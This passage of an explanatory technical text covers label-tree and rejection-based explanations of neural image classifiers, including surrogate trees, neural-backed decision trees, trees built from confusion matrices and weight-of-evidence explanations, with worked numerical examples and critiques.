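0.8z₁ + 0.3z₂ − 0.6z₃ ≥ 0

and the tree predicts cat if this is true and dog if it isn't. The activations in this network are never negative, so z₁ and z₂ can only favour cat and z₃ can only favour dog. If the three activations are 1, 1 and 0.5, the sum is 0.8 and the tree predicts cat. If we set z₁ and z₂ to zero, the sum falls to −0.3 and the tree predicts dog.

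Hada and colleagues made changes like this in the network by altering its activations. They left the weights alone and let the original last layers compute the label. To force a label, they followed the tree's path to that label's leaf. At each test along the path, they set to zero the activations that favoured the wrong branch and slightly increased those that favoured the right one. To prevent a label, they altered activations only for the test directly above each of that label's leaves, which steered inputs to the other branch.

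Forcing a label worked for all 16 labels, on nearly every photograph. Preventing a label also generally worked, though better for some labels than others. Where two labels had neighbouring leaves, the researchers could turn one into the other, but a small share of the photographs ended up with a third label. The changes depended on only about 200 of the 8,192 activations.

Hada and colleagues also trained a sparse linear classifier on the same activations. Its error was 9.8%, not much worse than the tree's, but when they used its weights to decide which activations to change, they couldn't force a single label. Two surrogates with similar accuracy can therefore differ greatly in what they reveal about the network.

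The experiments give better evidence of faithfulness than agreement does, because they show that the activations the tree relies on also control the network's output. Preventing a label is probably a harder test than forcing one, because it is supposed to leave the other predictions unchanged, whereas forcing a label removes much of the evidence for all the others. Neither experiment checks the order of the rejections. The researchers changed the activations for all the tests on a path at once, so the network would have responded the same way if the tests had come in a different order.

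The tree also doesn't show what the activations mean. An explanation such as "Rejected dog because z₁ and z₂ were high" doesn't help a reader until someone finds out what those neurons respond to, which Hada and colleagues describe as an open problem.

### A tree that equals the network

Researchers usually check a surrogate on a limited sample of inputs. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) distinguishes this from functional equivalence, where the surrogate and the model give the same output for every possible input. *Neural Networks are Decision Trees* (Aytekin, 2022) shows how to construct an equivalent tree for any network whose activation functions are piecewise linear (their graphs are made up of straight segments).

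The most common function of this type is the ReLU. A neuron with a ReLU computes a weighted sum of its inputs. If the sum is positive, the neuron is on and outputs the sum. Otherwise it is off and outputs 0. Once we know which neurons are on, the rest of the computation is multiplication by fixed weights and addition, so each logit is a linear function of the original input. Aytekin's tree has one level for each hidden neuron, and each level tests whether its neuron is on. A path through the tree therefore records whether each hidden neuron is on or off, and the leaf holds the linear functions that apply in that case.

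Each neuron can double the number of leaves in the tree, so d hidden neurons give up to 2ᵈ leaves. The six neurons in our TreeView example would give up to 64. Aytekin notes that a first layer with 64 filters already produces 2⁶⁴ branches, or about 18 billion billion. The network in TreeView's demonstration had 256 hidden neurons, which would give up to about 10⁷⁷ leaves.

Many of these leaves are unreachable because their tests contradict one another. Aytekin trained a small network to compute y = x² and reduced its tree from 16 leaves to 5. For example, an input below −1.16 is also below 0.32, so the second test is unnecessary. Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, save much more by building only the paths that training inputs take, and adding others when a new input requires them. They extrapolate from small datasets that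 a network with 10,000 hidden neurons would take between 3 and 30 minutes to convert, but could need up to 630 gigabytes of memory. They expect that image classifiers may still be too large. Because each test can involve all the input features, they don't suggest that people read the tree, and instead use it to calculate each feature's importance.

Besides its size, such a tree has another problem as an explanation by rejection. For example, suppose a network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two hidden neurons, A and B. Neuron A is on when x₁ is above 1 and then outputs x₁ − 1. Neuron B does the same with x₂. The logit for cat is A's output, the logit for dog is B's output, and the logit for car is always 0.5.

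| Neuron A | Neuron B | Logit for cat | Logit for dog | Logit for car | Possible predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | car |
| on | off | x₁ − 1 | 0 | 0.5 | cat, car |
| off | on | 0 | x₂ − 1 | 0.5 | dog, car |
| on | on | x₁ − 1 | x₂ − 1 | 0.5 | cat, dog, car |

If both neurons are on, the input reaches a leaf of the tree without any label being rejected. The inputs (3, 2), (2, 3) and (1.2, 1.2) all end at this leaf, yet the network predicts cat for the first, dog for the second and car for the third. We could extend the tree with tests that compare the logits and reject the remaining labels, and the reasons for these rejections would come from the formulas at the leaf. With both neurons on, cat's logit exceeds dog's by x₁ − x₂, so cat's logit is higher exactly when x₁ is larger than x₂. For a photograph, the corresponding formula would have a weight for every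 pixel.

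## How can a tree of labels be built from a network's final layer?

In 2020, Wan and colleagues introduced neural-backed decision trees (NBDTs), which are label trees built from the existing weights of a network's final layer. Hada and colleagues, by contrast, had to learn a new tree from a network's activations.

Wan, Dunlap and colleagues (2020) point out in *Making decision trees accurate again* that the final layer already amounts to a one-level tree, with a root and one leaf per label. The input goes to the leaf with the highest logit. This tree is nearly useless as an explanation because it rejects all the other labels at once. An NBDT inserts groups of labels between the root and the leaves.

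### Grouping the labels

A label's weight vector is its list of weights in the final layer. The label's logit is high when the list of activations in the last hidden layer, z, has large values where those weights are large. Two labels whose weight vectors point in similar directions therefore tend to have high logits for the same photographs, and the NBDT method treats them as similar.

Suppose z has only two activations and the four labels have these weights:

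| Label | Weight vector | Length | Normalised vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | (4, 3) | 5 | (0.80, 0.60) |
| Dog | (9, 12) | 15 | (0.60, 0.80) |
| Car | (4, −3) | 5 | (0.80, −0.60) |
| Truck | (5, −12) | 13 | (0.38, −0.92) |

We first normalise the vectors by dividing each by its length, so that only direction counts. The distance is then 0.28 between cat and dog and 0.53 between car and truck, while every other pair is at least 1.2 apart. Without this step, cat and car would be the closest pair, at a distance of 6 compared with 10.3 for cat and dog, only because dog's weights are so large.

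Next, we cluster the labels from the bottom up. We start with each label on its own and repeatedly merge the two closest labels or groups until one group contains everything. Here cat joins dog, car joins truck, and the two pairs meet at the root. The result is an induced hierarchy, a label tree built from the trained network's weights. According to Kang and Lin (2021), whose *Computing Class Hierarchies from Classifiers* proposes a rival method, Wan and colleagues used Ward's clustering, which chooses the merger that adds least to the total squared distance between the vectors and the mean of their group.

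Each merger joins two groups, so a tree for four labels has three inner nodes and a tree for a thousand labels has 999. The clustering uses only the weights as input, so unlike TreeView's, it needs no photographs.

### From groups to a prediction

To choose between animals and vehicles, the tree needs a score for each group. An NBDT gives every inner node a weight vector, which is the mean of the original (not normalised) weight vectors of the labels below it. In our example, animals have the vector (6.5, 7.5) and vehicles have (4.5, −7.5).

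At each node, a softmax turns the scores of the children into branch probabilities. If n_j is the weight vector of child j, then

P(child j) = exp(n_j · z) ÷ sum of exp(n_c · z) over all children c of the same node

Soft traversal then multiplies these probabilities along each path.

Suppose a photograph has z = (0.2, 0.1). The logits are 1.1 for cat, 3.0 for dog, 0.5 for car and −0.2 for truck. The animals' score is 6.5 × 0.2 + 7.5 × 0.1 = 2.05, and the vehicles' score is 0.15. A softmax over these two scores gives animals a probability of 0.87, and a softmax over cat and dog gives dog 0.87. The tree therefore gives dog a probability of 0.87 × 0.87 = 0.76, while the network's ordinary softmax over all four labels gives it 0.79.

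The two numbers differ because the tree averages logits. The animals' score of 2.05 is halfway between the logits of cat and dog, and Wan and colleagues show that, in general, an inner node's score is the mean of the logits below it. The tree for the cat photograph at the beginning instead added up the probabilities in each group, which reproduced the network's output exactly. To get the same result from scores, each group's score would have to be the logarithm of the sum of exp(logit) over its labels. That score is not a weighted sum of the activations, so the group would have no weight vector. Averaging keeps every decision in the tree as simple as a decision in the final layer, but the tree no longer computes the same function as the network.

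### When averaging changes the answer

Suppose the network gives another photograph the probabilities cat 0.40, dog 0.05, car 0.30 and truck 0.25, so its prediction is cat. We can compare two versions of the same tree:

| | Exact sums | Averaged weights |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| Vehicles | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Cat | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Dog | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Car | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Truck | 0.25 | 0.30 |

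With exact sums, hard traversal rejects the animal labels, including cat, which is the network's prediction. Soft traversal still predicts cat. With averaged weights, even soft traversal predicts car instead.

Averaging logits is equivalent to comparing the groups by the geometric means of their labels' probabilities. The mean is √(0.40 × 0.05) = 0.14 for the animals and √(0.30 × 0.25) = 0.27 for the vehicles, so the vehicles' share of the total is 0.66. Dog's very low probability lowers the animals' mean, although it has no bearing on whether the photograph shows a cat. A group with one very probable label and one very improbable label can therefore lose to a group with two moderately probable ones.

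Averaging also ignores the size of a group. If all four labels have the same logit and the tree first separates cat from the other three, exact sums give cat the correct probability of 0.25. Averages give it 0.50, because the two sides of the split have equal scores. In a lopsided tree, averaging therefore gives labels close to the root an advantage that isn't in the network's output.

### Retraining the network to fit the tree

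Wan and colleagues measured how much accuracy this costs. In one set of tests they used ResNet18, a fairly small image network, on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, two collections of small photographs with 100 and 200 labels. The table compares the network with its tree:

| Classifier | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 75.92% | 64.13% |
| Tree without retraining, hard traversal | 57.63% | 39.57% |
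| Tree without retraining, soft traversal | 61.93% | 45.51% |
| Tree after retraining, soft traversal | 77.09% | 64.23% |

Without retraining, soft traversal lost 14 percentage points of accuracy on CIFAR-100 and almost 19 on TinyImageNet. The whole loss comes from scoring groups of labels by averages, since with exact sums any tree would have matched the network's accuracy. The loss is probably larger on TinyImageNet because more labels mean more decisions on a typical path, and the errors multiply. Hard traversal lost a further 4 to 6 points.

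Retraining recovered the loss. The method keeps the tree fixed and trains the network to make its decisions well, using a combined loss, a number that training tries to make as small as possible:

loss = β × cross-entropy of the network's output + ω × cross-entropy of the tree's output

Cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true label. The tree supervision loss is the part that depends on the tree. Wan and colleagues increase its weight ω and reduce β during training, because this term slows learning early on, when the final layer's weights still mean little.

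Suppose the true label for the same photograph is cat. The averaged tree gives cat a probability of 0.34 × 0.89 = 0.30. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the loss splits into 1.08 for choosing animals and 0.12 for choosing cat among them. Nine-tenths of the loss comes from the first decision. The quickest way to reduce the loss is to raise the average logit of the animals, which means raising dog's logit as well as cat's. The second decision pulls dog's logit down, but by less. An ordinary cross-entropy loss would only push dog's logit down, because dog is the wrong answer.

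Retraining therefore encourages the network to give every animal label a high logit when the photograph shows a cat, so that the group's average logit becomes a good indicator of its highest logit. The original training did not encourage this pattern.

At least some of the tree's lead of about one point on CIFAR-100 comes from the extra training signal, so the lead is not evidence that a tree is a better way to classify. Retraining left the architecture unchanged, so Wan and colleagues could also run the retrained final layer without the tree, and this raised accuracy by up to about 2 points over the original network. The tree's lead of 0.10 points on TinyImageNet is too small to matter, and in another comparison in the same paper the tree scores 63.77%, slightly below the network.

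On ImageNet, which has a thousand labels, the tree reached 76.60% accuracy and the network 77.23%. No earlier tree with a thousand leaves had come so close to its network's accuracy. Wan and colleagues report that an earlier version of the tree, at 75.30%, was already about 14 points ahead of the best competing method based on decision trees. These were strong results for an interpretable classifier in 2020. Image classifiers have since become much more accurate, so the gap between each tree and its own network is now more informative than the scores.

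### Which model does the tree explain?

An NBDT does not directly explain why an existing network predicted cat. Without retraining, the tree often predicts a different label. After retraining, it describes a network with different weights, though its groups still come from clustering the original weights. A hospital could not use the retrained tree to account for a decision its classifier made last year.

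The reply is that the tree is no longer a surrogate, because it makes the prediction itself and its branch probabilities are part of the calculation. Frosst and Hinton made a similar case for their soft tree, but it lost a lot of accuracy, while an NBDT loses almost none. I find this reply convincing for a developer who can still choose which classifier to use, provided that the tree makes the predictions. If the developer retrains the network but then runs the final layer in the ordinary way to gain a little accuracy, the tree is a surrogate again.

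Even when the tree makes the prediction, it explains only the last part of the calculation. Li and colleagues find it unsurprising that an NBDT matches its network, because the method replaces only the final linear layer. The earlier layers, which turn pixels into activations that make the decisions easy, are as opaque as before. Li and colleagues argue that this greatly reduces interpretability, and they consider the decisions opaque too. At the root of our example, the tree chooses animals because 6.5z₁ + 7.5z₂ is larger than 4.5z₁ − 7.5z₂. In ResNet18 the same comparison has 512 activations on each side, and nobody knows what most of them represent. Hada and colleagues' sparse trees had the same problem, but they left the reader fewer activations to investigate.

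Like Frosst and Hinton's tree, an NBDT with soft traversal never fully rejects a label. For the photograph in the table above, the averaged tree would show the path "vehicle, car". The first step rejects cat and dog together, but cat finishes with a probability of 0.30 and dog with 0.04. Truck also finishes with 0.30, yet it stays a candidate until the end. A reader who took the sequence literally would think the tree had ruled out cat early, when cat was a close competitor.

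Printing the branch probabilities beside the path helps because readers can see that a first step at 0.66 is uncertain. Wan and colleagues do this in their demonstration. For one photograph of a cat, the tree's decisions were animal (99.47%), chordate (99.20%), carnivore (99.42%) and cat (99.86%). The product of these probabilities is 0.98, which leaves only about 0.02 for all the rejected labels together, so calling the steps rejections does no harm. Calling them rejections is a problem for uncertain predictions, which people are also most likely to want explained.

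### Names for the groups

The clustering produces groups without names, so Wan and colleagues take names from WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns by meaning, from specific to general. In WordNet, a cat is a kind of carnivore, and a carnivore is a kind of mammal. For each inner node, they look for the most specific term that covers all the labels below it. A node above cat and dog could be "carnivore", and one that also covers horse could be "mammal".

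These names are hypotheses about what a node has learned. The researchers test them with photographs of things that were not among the training labels, counting how many go to the expected side. For example, a node that separates animals from vehicles should send elephants to the animal side. A tree for CIFAR-10, which has ten labels, sorted both unseen animals and unseen vehicles with high accuracy. It also classified a zebra as an animal and then as an ungulate, a hoofed animal, before it had to assign one of the ten labels. When Wan and colleagues tested how accurately unseen labels were placed in such broad categories, NBDTs were up to 16 points more accurate than the original networks.

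The test shows that a name predicts where new photographs will go, but not that the property in the name is the reason. Most photographs of vehicles contain roads, sky or water, and a node that used those backgrounds would also send most photographs of elephants to the correct side. Wan and colleagues found that the decisions depended on context, shape and colour as well as object type.

A name can also be accurate without explaining the decision. In the demonstration above, the second decision was named "chordate", the group of animals that includes all vertebrates. But all the animals in CIFAR-10 (birds, cats, deer, dogs, frogs and horses) are chordates, so the tree cannot have rejected any of them at that step for not being one. Lipton would ask for a difference between the labels that stayed and the labels that were rejected, but WordNet only provides something that the remaining labels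 have in common.

On larger collections, many groups have no useful name. Wan and colleagues found names for every node of the CIFAR-10 tree but for only some nodes on ImageNet. WordNet organizes things by kind, so it has no entry that groups a fish with a boat for appearing in water, or a pencil with a wire for being long and thin. An induced hierarchy can easily contain such groups, since the network's weights reflect whatever helps to classify photographs.

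### Would a ready-made tree be better?

WordNet, which supplies the names, could also supply the tree, so that every group would have a name from the start. Wan and colleagues tried this. They also tried a standard decision-tree algorithm, which builds a tree from the network's activations and chooses each split to reduce uncertainty about the label as much as possible (information gain). They retrained the network for each tree, and the induced hierarchy gave the best accuracy.

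They attribute WordNet's weaker result to its grouping of things by meaning rather than appearance. A bird is an animal, so WordNet places it nearer to a cat than to an aeroplane, but in photographs birds and aeroplanes often share a background of sky. A network that has to give birds and cats similar scores must work against that resemblance. The weakness of the information-gain tree is that it depends on the particular training examples and can fit chance patterns in them. Later researchers have also taken label trees from outside the classifier, such as from models trained on both pictures and text.

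There is a trade-off between a tree that people can read and one that suits the network. Wan and colleagues argue that it disappears as networks improve, because more accurate networks produce more interpretable trees. They base this on two CIFAR-10 trees. The tree from WideResNet, a large and accurate network, separated animals cleanly from vehicles, while the tree from ResNet10, which was 4 points less accurate, put frog, cat and airplane in the same group.

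Two trees are weak evidence for such a general claim. The strange group might have appeared because ResNet10 treated frogs, cats and airplanes as similar, or because the clustering of its weight vectors was a poor guide to how it classified photographs. Building the tree differently from the same kind of network can help decide between these explanations.

### Trees from a classifier's mistakes

Kang and Lin ignore the weights and group labels that the classifier often mistakes for each other. They start from its confusion matrix, a table that counts how many test inputs with each true label received each predicted label. Suppose we test our classifier on 100 photographs of each label:

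| True label | Predicted cat | Predicted dog | Predicted car | Predicted truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 89 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Dog | 14 | 86 | 0 | 0 |
| Car | 0 | 0 | 92 | 8 |
| Truck | 0 | 0 | 6 | 94 |

The similarity of two labels is the average of their two confusion rates:

S(i, j) = ½ × (share of i predicted as j + share of j predicted as i)

This gives 0.12 for cat and dog, 0.07 for car and truck, 0.005 for cat and car, and 0 for the other pairs. Two labels merge if their similarity is above zero and, within a small tolerance, at least as high as either label's similarity to any other label. Kang and Lin usually set the tolerance to 5% or 10% of the highest similarity in the table. Cat merges with dog and car with truck in the same round. The similarity of the two new groups is the average over the four pairs that take one label from each group, 0.005 ÷ 4 ≈ 0.001. This is above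 zero, so the groups merge at the root, which gives the same tree as before.

The tolerance allows more than two labels to merge at once. If three labels are about equally similar, they form a single group with three leaves, and one step inside this group can reject two labels. The tree therefore doesn't impose an order that the confusions don't support. A tree from Ward's clustering has to split the three labels into a pair and a single label, even if the difference in similarity is negligible.

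Kang and Lin also offer a version in which one label can belong to several groups. A cat resembles a dog in some ways and a tiger in others, so the tree may contain one group with cat and dog and another with cat and tiger. Rejecting the second group removes only tiger, because cat remains in the first. This version is closer to an ordinary decision tree, where a label can appear at several leaves.

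On CIFAR-10, Kang and Lin built trees from ResNet10 (93.64% accuracy) and a WideResNet (97.61%). The trees were almost the same, differing mainly in where they placed frog. The ResNet10 tree grouped it with bird, while the WideResNet tree separated it from the other animals. More surprisingly, the ResNet10 tree was identical to the induced hierarchy that Wan and colleagues obtained from WideResNet.

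This result weakens the claim that a less accurate network yields a less sensible tree. ResNet10's mistakes gave no reason to group frogs, cats and airplanes together, so the odd group in its induced hierarchy probably comes more from the clustering of weights than from how the network classifies. The result also shows that weights and mistakes can give different trees for the same type of network, so there is no single hierarchy that can be called the network's own.

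To compare accuracy, Kang and Lin retrained networks with the tree supervision loss but used their own trees:

| Network | Tree | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | from weights | 94.82% | 77.09% |
| ResNet18 | from confusions | 95.03% | 76.16% |
| WideResNet | from weights | 97.55% | 82.97% |
| WideResNet | from confusions | 97.71% | 83.22% |

The confusion tree did better in three of the four comparisons and the weight tree in the other, always by less than a point. Kang and Lin don't report how much results vary between training runs, so these differences may be due to chance. The choice between the two trees seems to make little difference once the network has been retrained to fit one.

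The tree depends on how similarity is defined. Kang and Lin describe an earlier method that compares whole rows of the confusion matrix by their Euclidean distance, and they found its tree for ResNet10 hard to justify. This is probably because correct predictions dominate each row, so two labels can appear close just because both have few correct predictions, even if the classifier never confuses them with each other.

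A confusion matrix requires only the classifier's predictions on labelled data, so the method works even when the weights are secret or the classifier has no final layer. Kang and Lin applied it to a program that identifies the native language of people speaking English, and the tree grouped Hindi with Telugu and separated Chinese, Japanese and Korean from the rest. Another tree, built from a classifier of written text, separated English and German from French, Spanish, Portuguese and Italian. The method supplies only the groups, so explaining a single prediction also requires branch probabilities, which can be obtained, for example, by summing the classifier's output probabilities.

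Grouping labels by how often they are confused also requires the classifier to make mistakes. A WideResNet with 97.61% accuracy makes about 240 mistakes on the 10,000 test photographs of CIFAR-10, or roughly five for each of the 45 pairs of labels. ImageNet has 499,500 pairs, and a network with 77.23% accuracy makes about 11,400 mistakes on the 50,000 photographs normally used for testing, so the vast majority of pairs have no confusions. As classifiers improve, there is less evidence for the groups. If a classifier made no mistakes, Kang and Lin's algorithm would place every label directly under the root, leaving a single step that rejects all the alternatives at once.

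## How can each rejection be stated as weighed evidence?

The label trees of Wan and colleagues and of Kang and Lin group the labels but don't show why a particular photograph belongs with one group rather than the other. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues make that reason the main part of the explanation. At each rejection step, their method calculates each feature's weight of evidence, a measure popularised by the statistician I. J. Good, which here is how strongly the feature favours the labels that stay over the labels that go. *Weight of Evidence as a Basis for Human-Oriented Explanations* (Alvarez-Melis, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2019) outlined the method at a workshop before the fuller paper of 2021.

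### Evidence as a change in the odds

The odds of a hypothesis are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. If one patient in 21 has flu, the odds of flu are 1 to 20. Suppose a doctor learns that a patient has a fever, and this raises the odds to 1 to 10. The odds have doubled, and the weight of evidence is the logarithm of that change, ln 2 = 0.69:

weight of evidence = log(odds after seeing the evidence ÷ odds before)

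A second definition compares how likely the evidence is under each hypothesis:

weight of evidence = log(P(evidence | hypothesis) ÷ P(evidence | alternative))

In the example, a fever is twice as common among patients with flu as among patients without it. The two definitions agree because of Bayes' rule, which gives P(flu | fever) = P(fever | flu) × P(flu) ÷ P(fever). If we write the same equation for "no flu" and divide the first by the second, P(fever) cancels:

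odds of flu given fever = (P(fever | flu) ÷ P(fever | no flu)) × odds of flu

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log-odds after = log-odds before + weight of evidence

A positive weight favours the hypothesis and a negative weight counts against it. The prior log-odds are the log-odds before seeing the evidence, and depend only on how common the hypothesis is. The fever favours flu, but flu is still unlikely because it was rare before the fever was considered. A classifier's output probability combines the weight of evidence with the prior log-odds. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues want to show them separately because people, including doctors, often neglect how common a disease is.

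They also provide a scale on which a weight below 1.15 is not worth mentioning, one between 1.15 and 2.3 is substantial, one up to 4.61 is strong, and anything higher is decisive. These boundaries correspond to likelihood ratios of roughly 3, 10 and 100. The scale uses natural logarithms, although the tutorial that contains it gives log 2 as 0.30, which is the base-10 value.

### Adding up the features

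An input usually has many features, and their weights add up. The probability of two features under a hypothesis is the probability of the first multiplied by the probability of the second given the first, so their total weight is the weight of the first plus the weight of the second given the first.

In the cat photograph from the beginning, the first step rejected the vehicles. Suppose we know how often three features occur in each group, and that the features are independent within each group:

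| Feature of the photograph | Share of animal photographs | Share of vehicle photographs | Weight for animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texture like fur | 80% | 20% | ln 4 = 1.39 |
| No visible wheels | 90% | 30% | ln 3 = 1.10 |
| Outdoor setting | 60% | 80% | ln 0.75 = −0.29 |

The total is 2.20, or ln 9. If animals and vehicles are equally common, the odds after seeing the evidence are 9 to 1, which matches the earlier split of 0.90 against 0.10. The explanation now includes reasons, one of which counts against the prediction. Each weight compares the labels kept with the labels rejected, as Lipton requires.

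With thousands of features, such a table would be unreadable, so Alvarez-Melis and colleagues combine features into groups, such as related symptoms or regions of an image, and give each group one weight. In an example with breast tumours, they reduced 30 measurements to 10 groups. The prior log-odds and the groups for radius and area counted slightly against "malignant", but concavity and compactness outweighed them, so the classifier predicted "malignant".

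When features are not independent, the order in which we consider them affects their weights. Suppose 80% of vehicle photographs and 20% of animal photographs show wheels, and a road is visible exactly when wheels are. If we take wheels first, they get a weight of 1.39 for vehicles and the road gets 0, because it adds no new information. Taking the road first reverses the weights. The total is the same, but the reader gets a different reason for the result. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues suggest using known dependencies to choose the order, or else choosing it randomly or by the size of the weights.

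### The sequence of rejections

The method repeats four steps:

1. Choose a subset of the remaining labels that includes the predicted label.
2. Show the prior log-odds of this subset against the other remaining labels.
3. Show the weight of each feature or feature group for the subset against the others, and the total.
4. Reject the others, and stop if only the predicted label is left.

For the cat photograph, with all four labels equally common, the prior log-odds are zero at both steps. The evidence for animals against vehicles is ln(0.90 ÷ 0.10) = 2.20, and the evidence for cat against dog is ln(0.70 ÷ 0.20) = 1.25. Both are substantial on the scale.

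Alvarez-Melis and colleagues give a real example with six labels, from the material for their interview study. A random forest predicted which section of a news website had published an article, and gave "business" a probability of 0.75:

| Labels kept | Labels rejected | Prior log-odds | Weight of evidence | Log-odds after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| business, social media, world | entertainment, lifestyle, tech | 0.03 | 1.96 | 1.99 |
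| business, social media | world | 0.02 | 3.74 | 3.76 |
| business | social media | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.92 |

The last row shows why it helps to separate the prior from the evidence. The forest favoured business over social media by a fair margin, but more than half of that margin came from business articles being about 2.7 times as common in the data. The evidence from the article itself was too weak to be worth mentioning. The values in the last column convert to probabilities of 0.88, 0.98 and 0.87, and their product is 0.75, the forest's probability for business.

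### Which labels should go first?

When the labels have a natural grouping, such as viral and bacterial diseases, the method can use it, but a step may then reject the group that the evidence favours. The photograph from the previous section has probabilities of 0.40 for cat, 0.05 for dog, 0.30 for car and 0.25 for truck. Separating animals from vehicles gives a weight of ln(0.45 ÷ 0.55) = −0.20, which slightly favours the vehicles. The method still rejects them because it has to keep cat, the predicted label.

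Without a natural grouping, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues choose the subset U with the highest value of

weight of evidence for U against the other remaining labels − R(U)

The penalty R(U) grows with the difference between the size of U and half the number of remaining labels. It discourages steps that reject very few labels or nearly all of them. If every step halves the set, narrowing k labels to one takes about log₂ k steps.

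Here are all the possible first steps for the photograph, with equal priors and a penalty of 0 for an even split and 1 for an uneven one:

| Labels kept | Labels rejected | Weight of evidence | Weight minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat, car | dog, truck | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| cat, car, truck | dog | 1.85 | 0.85 |
| cat, truck | dog, car | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| cat, dog | car, truck | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| cat | dog, car, truck | 0.69 | −0.31 |
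| cat, dog, car | truck | 0.00 | −1.00 |
| cat, dog, truck | car | −0.25 | −1.25 |

Keeping cat and car scores best, but only by 0.847 to 0.846. The evidence for the first step is then positive, and the second step compares cat with car, with a weight of ln(0.40 ÷ 0.30) = 0.29. This describes the prediction better than the split into animals and vehicles did, because the close decision comes last and has a small weight.

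When all labels are equally common, the weight compares the average probability of the labels kept with the average probability of those rejected. For a given number of labels to keep, the best choice is therefore always the most probable ones. This ensures that the evidence never counts against the group kept, but the resulting groups may not make sense to a reader. Few people could name, for example, something that cats and cars share and that dogs and trucks lack.

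Averaging also undermines the halving. Suppose there are a thousand equally common labels, and the classifier gives cat 0.90 and spreads the rest evenly. Rejecting every label except cat has a weight of 9.10, while keeping cat and 499 others has a weight of 2.94. The 2021 paper scales the penalty to lie between 0 and 1, which is too small to offset this gap. The method would therefore reject all 999 labels in one step, which Alvarez-Melis and colleagues wanted to avoid. Their 2019 version squares the difference in size and multiplies it by an adjustable constant, which can make the penalty large enough.

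### Where do the likelihoods come from?

The total weight at each step is easy to calculate for any classifier that outputs probabilities, since it is the log-odds after seeing the input minus the prior log-odds. Dividing the total among features is much harder, because it requires the likelihoods, which describe how often a feature has a certain value among inputs with a certain label. A neural network classifier doesn't calculate these, since it maps the input directly to the probabilities of the labels.

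For such a black box, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues run a set of inputs through the classifier and fit a separate model of the likelihoods to its predictions, much as one would fit a surrogate tree. They fit this model only once, whereas LIME, a popular method that scores features with a simple surrogate, fits a new surrogate for every prediction.

The likelihood model that needs the least computation is Gaussian naive Bayes, which describes each feature with one bell curve per label. Suppose ear length averages 6 cm for cats and 9 cm for dogs, with a standard deviation of 2 cm for both. An ear of 7 cm is half a standard deviation from the cat average and one from the dog average. Its weight for cat against dog is ½ × (1² − 0.5²) = 0.375.

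"Naive" refers to the assumption that features are independent within each label, which lets us add their separate weights in any order. In the example with wheels and roads, adding the weights counts the same evidence twice. The total becomes 2.77 instead of 1.39, so the odds become 16 to 1 instead of 4 to 1.

The assumption causes another problem when a step compares groups of labels, because features can be independent within every label but not within a group of labels. Suppose a group has equal numbers of cats and dogs, 90% of the cats and 10% of the dogs have pointed ears, and 10% of the cats and 90% of the dogs wear a collar. If the features are independent within each label, 9% of the cats and 9% of the dogs have both, so 9% of the whole group does. But half the group has pointed ears and half wears a collar, so multiplying the figures for the group gives 25%.

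The news example used a Gaussian naive Bayes model to explain the random forest, so it is surprising that the probabilities from its three steps multiply to exactly the forest's probability. The cause is probably the code's "total_woe_correction" setting, which seems to adjust the total weight of evidence to match the classifier. If so, the match doesn't show that the weights of the individual features are right.

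Images are the hardest case. Neighbouring pixels usually have almost the same brightness, so naive Bayes would count the same evidence many times. A model without that assumption has to learn how probable a whole image is for each label, which is much harder than choosing the label. In 2021, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues said this difficulty limited their method's use for images.

They had tried this once, in the 2019 workshop paper, with a neural network that classified handwritten digits. They divided each image into blocks of 7 × 7 pixels and estimated the likelihoods with a masked autoregressive flow, a neural network that learns the probability of data. For one image, a step kept 4 and 9 and rejected 3 and 7. The blocks with the most evidence were in places where the strokes would be unusual for a 3 or a 7. This is a plausible explanation of the prediction, but they didn't measure how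 accurate the weights of evidence were.

Even perfect likelihoods would not show what the network relies on. A road that the network ignores could still get a large weight just because roads often appear in photographs of vehicles.

### Experiments with naive Bayes classifiers

Alvarez-Melis and colleagues tested how well the weights can be estimated. They trained a Gaussian naive Bayes classifier on 1,000 artificial examples and used the likelihoods it calculates to work out the true weights. They then treated the classifier as a black box, fitted a second model to its predictions on a separate sample, and compared the estimated weights with the true ones for ten test inputs. The estimates improved with sample size and worsened gradually as the number of features grew, both in squared error and in how well they ranked the features.

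The second model was also a Gaussian naive Bayes model, so its assumptions were correct by design. The experiment measured the error from a limited sample. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues acknowledge that it did not measure the error from applying naive Bayes to a classifier that works differently, such as a neural network.

Their other experiment tested robustness, meaning whether a small change in the input causes only a small change in the explanation. Around each input, they searched for the nearby point with the largest value of

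change in the weights ÷ change in the input

If the input changes by 0.1 and the weights of evidence change by 0.05, the ratio is 0.5. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues prefer ratios somewhat below 1, because an explanation with a very high ratio is unstable and one with a ratio near 0 hardly responds to the input. They trained Gaussian naive Bayes classifiers on datasets from the UCI repository and compared their method with LIME and with SHAP, which scores a feature by how the prediction changes without it. On all but one dataset, the ratios for weights of evidence were on average at least as close to the ideal as those for LIME and SHAP.

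I would not read much into this comparison. The ratio depends on the units of the explanation, and weights of evidence are in log-odds while LIME and SHAP scores usually refer to probabilities. The classifiers were again naive Bayes models, whose weights change smoothly with the input. The experiment also tested only the feature weights, not the choice of which labels to reject. In the table of first steps above, a tiny change in the probabilities could make the method reject dog alone instead of dog and truck.

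### Evidence from a network's own features

For logistic regression, which predicts one of two labels from a weighted sum of features, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues show that each feature's weight of evidence is its value times its coefficient, assuming the features don't interact. We can read the final layer of a network the same way when two labels remain. In the previous section, a photograph with activations of 0.2 and 0.1 had a logit of 3.0 for dog and 1.1 for cat. Of the difference of 1.9, the first activation contributes 1.0 and the second 0.9. This method doesn't require estimating the likelihoods, but the reasons it gives are again unnamed activations.

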